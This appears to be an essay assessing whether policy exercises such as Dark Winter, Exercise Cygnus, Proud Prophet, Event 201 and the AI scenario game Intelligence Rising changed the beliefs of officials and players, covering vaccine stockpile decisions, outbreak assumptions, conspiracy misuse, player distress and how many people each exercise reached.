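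The organisers then briefed Vice President Dick Cheney, Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge and leaders in Congress, and several players testified at hearings. Barrett writes that the White House briefings won support for a national vaccination campaign, but he cites only SourceWatch, a wiki. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy*, President Bush did announce such a campaign in December 2002, for about 500,000 troops and other personnel and up to 500,000 civilian health workers.

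The dates make it hard to give the exercise much of the credit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) orders 40 million doses, due by 2004 |
| June 2001 | Dark Winter |
| September 2001 | Terrorists attack New York and Washington; the CDC raises its order to 54 million doses, due by late 2002 |
| October 2001 | Anthrax letters cause illness and death |
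| March 2002 | Orders now total 209 million doses |
| December 2002 | Bush announces the vaccination programme |

The first order came nine months before the exercise, according to a press release from the US health department (HHS, 2001). The organisers knew about it, since their own account, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, mentions the contract. In the month of the exercise, the CDC's vaccine advisers still considered the risk of smallpox too low to justify vaccinating people in advance. The CDC asked them to reconsider after the attacks that autumn. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) concludes that the decision to vaccinate makes sense only in light of those attacks.

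Dark Winter may still have affected what officials feared after the attacks. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to the scenario several times, and Cheney reportedly wanted widespread vaccination before any outbreak. But Donald Henderson, who had founded the centre that helped to design the exercise, opposed widespread vaccination because the vaccine could kill. The Institute of Medicine found little information about how top officials made the decision, so one can say only that the exercise gave worried officials a detailed scenario to fear.

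Even if the exercise did change Cheney's and Ridge's minds, neither man had played in it. They were briefed as part of a series that included a video of the simulated outbreak. One committee chairman who watched the video said he felt as though he had been in the middle of a movie. Any influence on these men came from a film and from the testimony of people they trusted. Playing may have made Nunn and Keating more convincing witnesses, which is a less familiar argument for role-play and perhaps a better one. Some consequences are easier to trace; Lakoff reports, for example, that the CDC later paid RAND to design and run preparedness exercises around the country.

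### Ten infections per patient

The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. They had examined 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and based the figure on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. Lakoff says they chose this figure because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely.

Barrett objects that the Yugoslav outbreak was severe for local reasons. Kosovo had 5 per cent of the country's people but 71 per cent of the cases, its clinics were poor, and in some villages up to 30 per cent of the population was unvaccinated. The pilgrim who probably brought the virus home infected none of the 37 other passengers on his bus. Michael Lane, a former director of the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, says in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that a patient rarely infected more than two or three people. But *Transmission patterns of smallpox*,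 a review of outbreaks since the Second World War, lists published estimates from 3 to 6.9 and warns against using any single number, because circumstances varied so much.

The choice of number matters because the cases multiply. The table shows how the disease would spread from the 3,000 people infected in the malls if nothing slowed it.

| New infections per patient | First round | Second round | Third round |
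|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 6.9 | 20,700 | about 143,000 | about 986,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

If each patient infects ten others, the third round of infections alone matches the worst case that frightened the council, but that round is 37 times smaller if each patient infects three. The designers said their assumptions were not meant as predictions, but a defence secretary who cites the scenario is unlikely to repeat that caveat.

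The lesson about vaccine stocks is better supported. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* estimates that an attack with 100 initial cases would require about 9 million doses, or about 3.3 million if each patient infected only two others. Dark Winter began with 30 times as many cases, and multiplying even the lower estimate by 30 gives about 100 million doses. That calculation is crude, since many of the same people would need vaccinating in either case, but 12 million doses would probably have been too few for an attack of that size. The exercise also assumed that terrorists could infect 3,000 people at once, which it could not test.

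### Exercise Cygnus

Britain's Exercise Cygnus offers a better test than Dark Winter of whether an exercise changes a government whose members take part, because it included serving ministers, while Dark Winter's players were mostly former officials. Over three days in October 2016, more than 900 people from ministries, the health service and local emergency groups responded to a fictional influenza pandemic already in its seventh week.

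The official report, finished in 2017, concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were insufficient for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 lessons, including the need to plan how care homes and other social services would cope if hospitals discharged patients early. Officials set up a board to improve readiness and drafted emergency legislation. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers used that draft to prepare the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020.

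Evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry showed that by June 2020 the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. Preparing to leave the European Union without a deal was more urgent and had taken staff away from pandemic planning in 2018 and 2019. The delay therefore does not necessarily mean that the people who played Cygnus had forgotten it or stopped caring.

The exercise also gave ministers no chance to practise stopping the disease early, because it started in the seventh week of the outbreak. Jeremy Hunt, who was health secretary at the time of the exercise, told the inquiry that the planning had concentrated on coping with mass deaths, not preventing them. In 2024 the inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Carrying out all 22 lessons from the exercise would have helped care homes more than it would have helped build a mass testing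 system.

### Nuclear war in 1983

Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon war game, is said to have changed American nuclear policy. It ran for about two weeks in June 1983, and its players included the real defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey. Paul Bracken, a strategist who also took part, wrote in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that the game ended with half a billion dead and that officials afterwards dropped several ideas about limited nuclear strikes. He was recalling events from almost 30 years earlier, and much of the record is still secret.

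The other event was *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November. William Adams and colleagues surveyed the public before and after the broadcast and found little change in opinions about nuclear policy. Perhaps most viewers already thought nuclear war would be dreadful and had decided what to do about it.

President Reagan had seen a tape of the film in October. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and see that nuclear war never happened. This was not an obvious change in his position, since he had said in April 1982, before either the game or the film, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

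Reagan took a more conciliatory tone toward the Soviet Union in January 1984. By then, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, the Pentagon had briefed him on its plans for nuclear war, and a NATO exercise called Able Archer had alarmed some Soviet officials. A historian who wants to credit Proud Prophet or *The Day After* with the change has to explain why these events would not have produced it on their own.

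### Event 201 and the claim of a plan

An exercise can also have unintended consequences. On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation held Event 201 in New York and streamed it online. Fifteen people from business, government and public health discussed a fictional coronavirus that spread from pigs in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. Within weeks, people in Wuhan were falling ill with a real coronavirus.

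Some people online concluded that the organisers had predicted the pandemic, and others that they had planned it. They could use authentic clips from the recordings, which showed officials discussing a coronavirus before the pandemic. In August 2020 the conspiracy film *Plandemic: Indoctornation* used the exercise as part of its case.

The Johns Hopkins centre replied on 24 January 2020 that it had made no prediction, that the virus in the exercise was fictional, and that the figures used to calculate the 65 million deaths did not resemble those for the new disease. The timing is also less remarkable than it looks, because a pandemic that began in almost any month of 2018 or 2019 would have closely followed some exercise. The same centre had staged another pandemic exercise, Clade X, in May 2018, and the US health department ran one called Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019.

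The centre's page on Dark Winter now opens with a notice that the scenario and the modelling inputs were fictional. The notice may deter some misuse, but it fits poorly with the designers' explanation that they took the rate of spread from real outbreaks.

Secrecy can also raise suspicion. The British government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it, and by then many people suspected a cover-up. Organisers would probably do better to publish the scenario, its assumptions and the reason for choosing them on the day of the exercise. This won't persuade determined conspiracy theorists, but journalists who want to check the story won't have to rely on clips.

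### Distress and helplessness

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) says that the players "watched helplessly" as smallpox spread. The designers had set up the exercise so that no decision could avert disaster. Barrett reports that the players came away with a strong impression that they had done little to contain the outbreak.

The players' helplessness may have served the organisers' purpose, because it supported the case for buying vaccine before an attack. These players also had access to policymakers. Nunn could go to Congress and argue for vaccinating emergency workers in advance, but a student who plays out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI has no such access.

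World Climate gives players more control. An undergraduate told Rooney-Varga and colleagues, "I was surprised how angry I became", while a high school student felt empowered by being part of something larger. During the debrief, a group that failed can keep using the climate model to look for pledges that would have succeeded. An AI game has no comparable model, but replaying one turning point could serve the same purpose. The facilitator should also tell players if the ending was unavoidable, because otherwise they may blame themselves or one another.

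The television network ABC took similar steps when it showed *The Day After*. It distributed guides in advance and followed the film with a live discussion whose panel included the astronomer Carl Sagan and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. Nobody knows how much such measures help after an exercise. Suzanna Rose and colleagues (2002) reviewed trials of single counselling sessions after real traumas and found no evidence that the sessions prevented post-traumatic stress disorder. An upsetting game is far milder than a car crash, but the finding is a reason to check on players a few days later rather than assume that a half-hour discussion was enough.

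The people who run exercises may also need checking on, because they go through catastrophic scenarios repeatedly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that facilitating Intelligence Rising has made them swing between pessimism and optimism, and that they sometimes find it hard to reconcile what they have experienced in the games with their daily lives.

### A few players or a hundred million viewers

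Intelligence Rising has had between about 400 and 760 players, an estimate based on the size of its games. The five conference games had 20 to 60 players each, or 100 to 300 in total, and the other 38 usually had 8 to 12 each, or 304 to 456 in total. If every game was in the middle of its range, the total would be about 580, though some people may have played twice.

| | People reached | Period |
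|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | About 400 to 760 | September 2020 to July 2024 |
| World Climate | More than 42,000, in 77 countries | August 2015 to May 2018 |
| *The Day After* | About 100 million | One evening in November 1983 |

World Climate reached about as many people every two weeks as Intelligence Rising did in almost four years. World Climate's computer model is free, and France, Germany and South Korea have made the exercise an official resource for schools. Intelligence Rising depends on skilled facilitators, who are much harder to find than a free model.

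The number of players matters less when they are the people who make the decisions, like the twelve ministers. This is a good argument for Cygnus and for RAND's games with senior European officials.

The argument fits Intelligence Rising less well. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI, so the players were closer to the subject than a television audience. But experts may not have the authority to make decisions. The four games for AI companies probably had only 32 to 48 players in total, and the study doesn't report their jobs. It lists no games for governments, and only seven games took place in the United States.

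The players' expertise also limits how much the game can change what they think. People who already work on AI risk need less persuading that it exists, though they might still learn something about how agreements fail. The students and trainees among them may one day hold important posts, but the effect would have to last ten years rather than three months to influence their decisions there.

The facilitators have come to doubt that informing powerful people is enough. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that information and lobbying alone will not change how companies and governments develop AI, and that their incentives must change too. The head of an AI company might leave a game convinced that racing is dangerous, but she would still face pressure from investors and from a rival about to release a better system. If the rival had played in the same game, each would at least know that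 the other had seen the same thing, and one could call the other.
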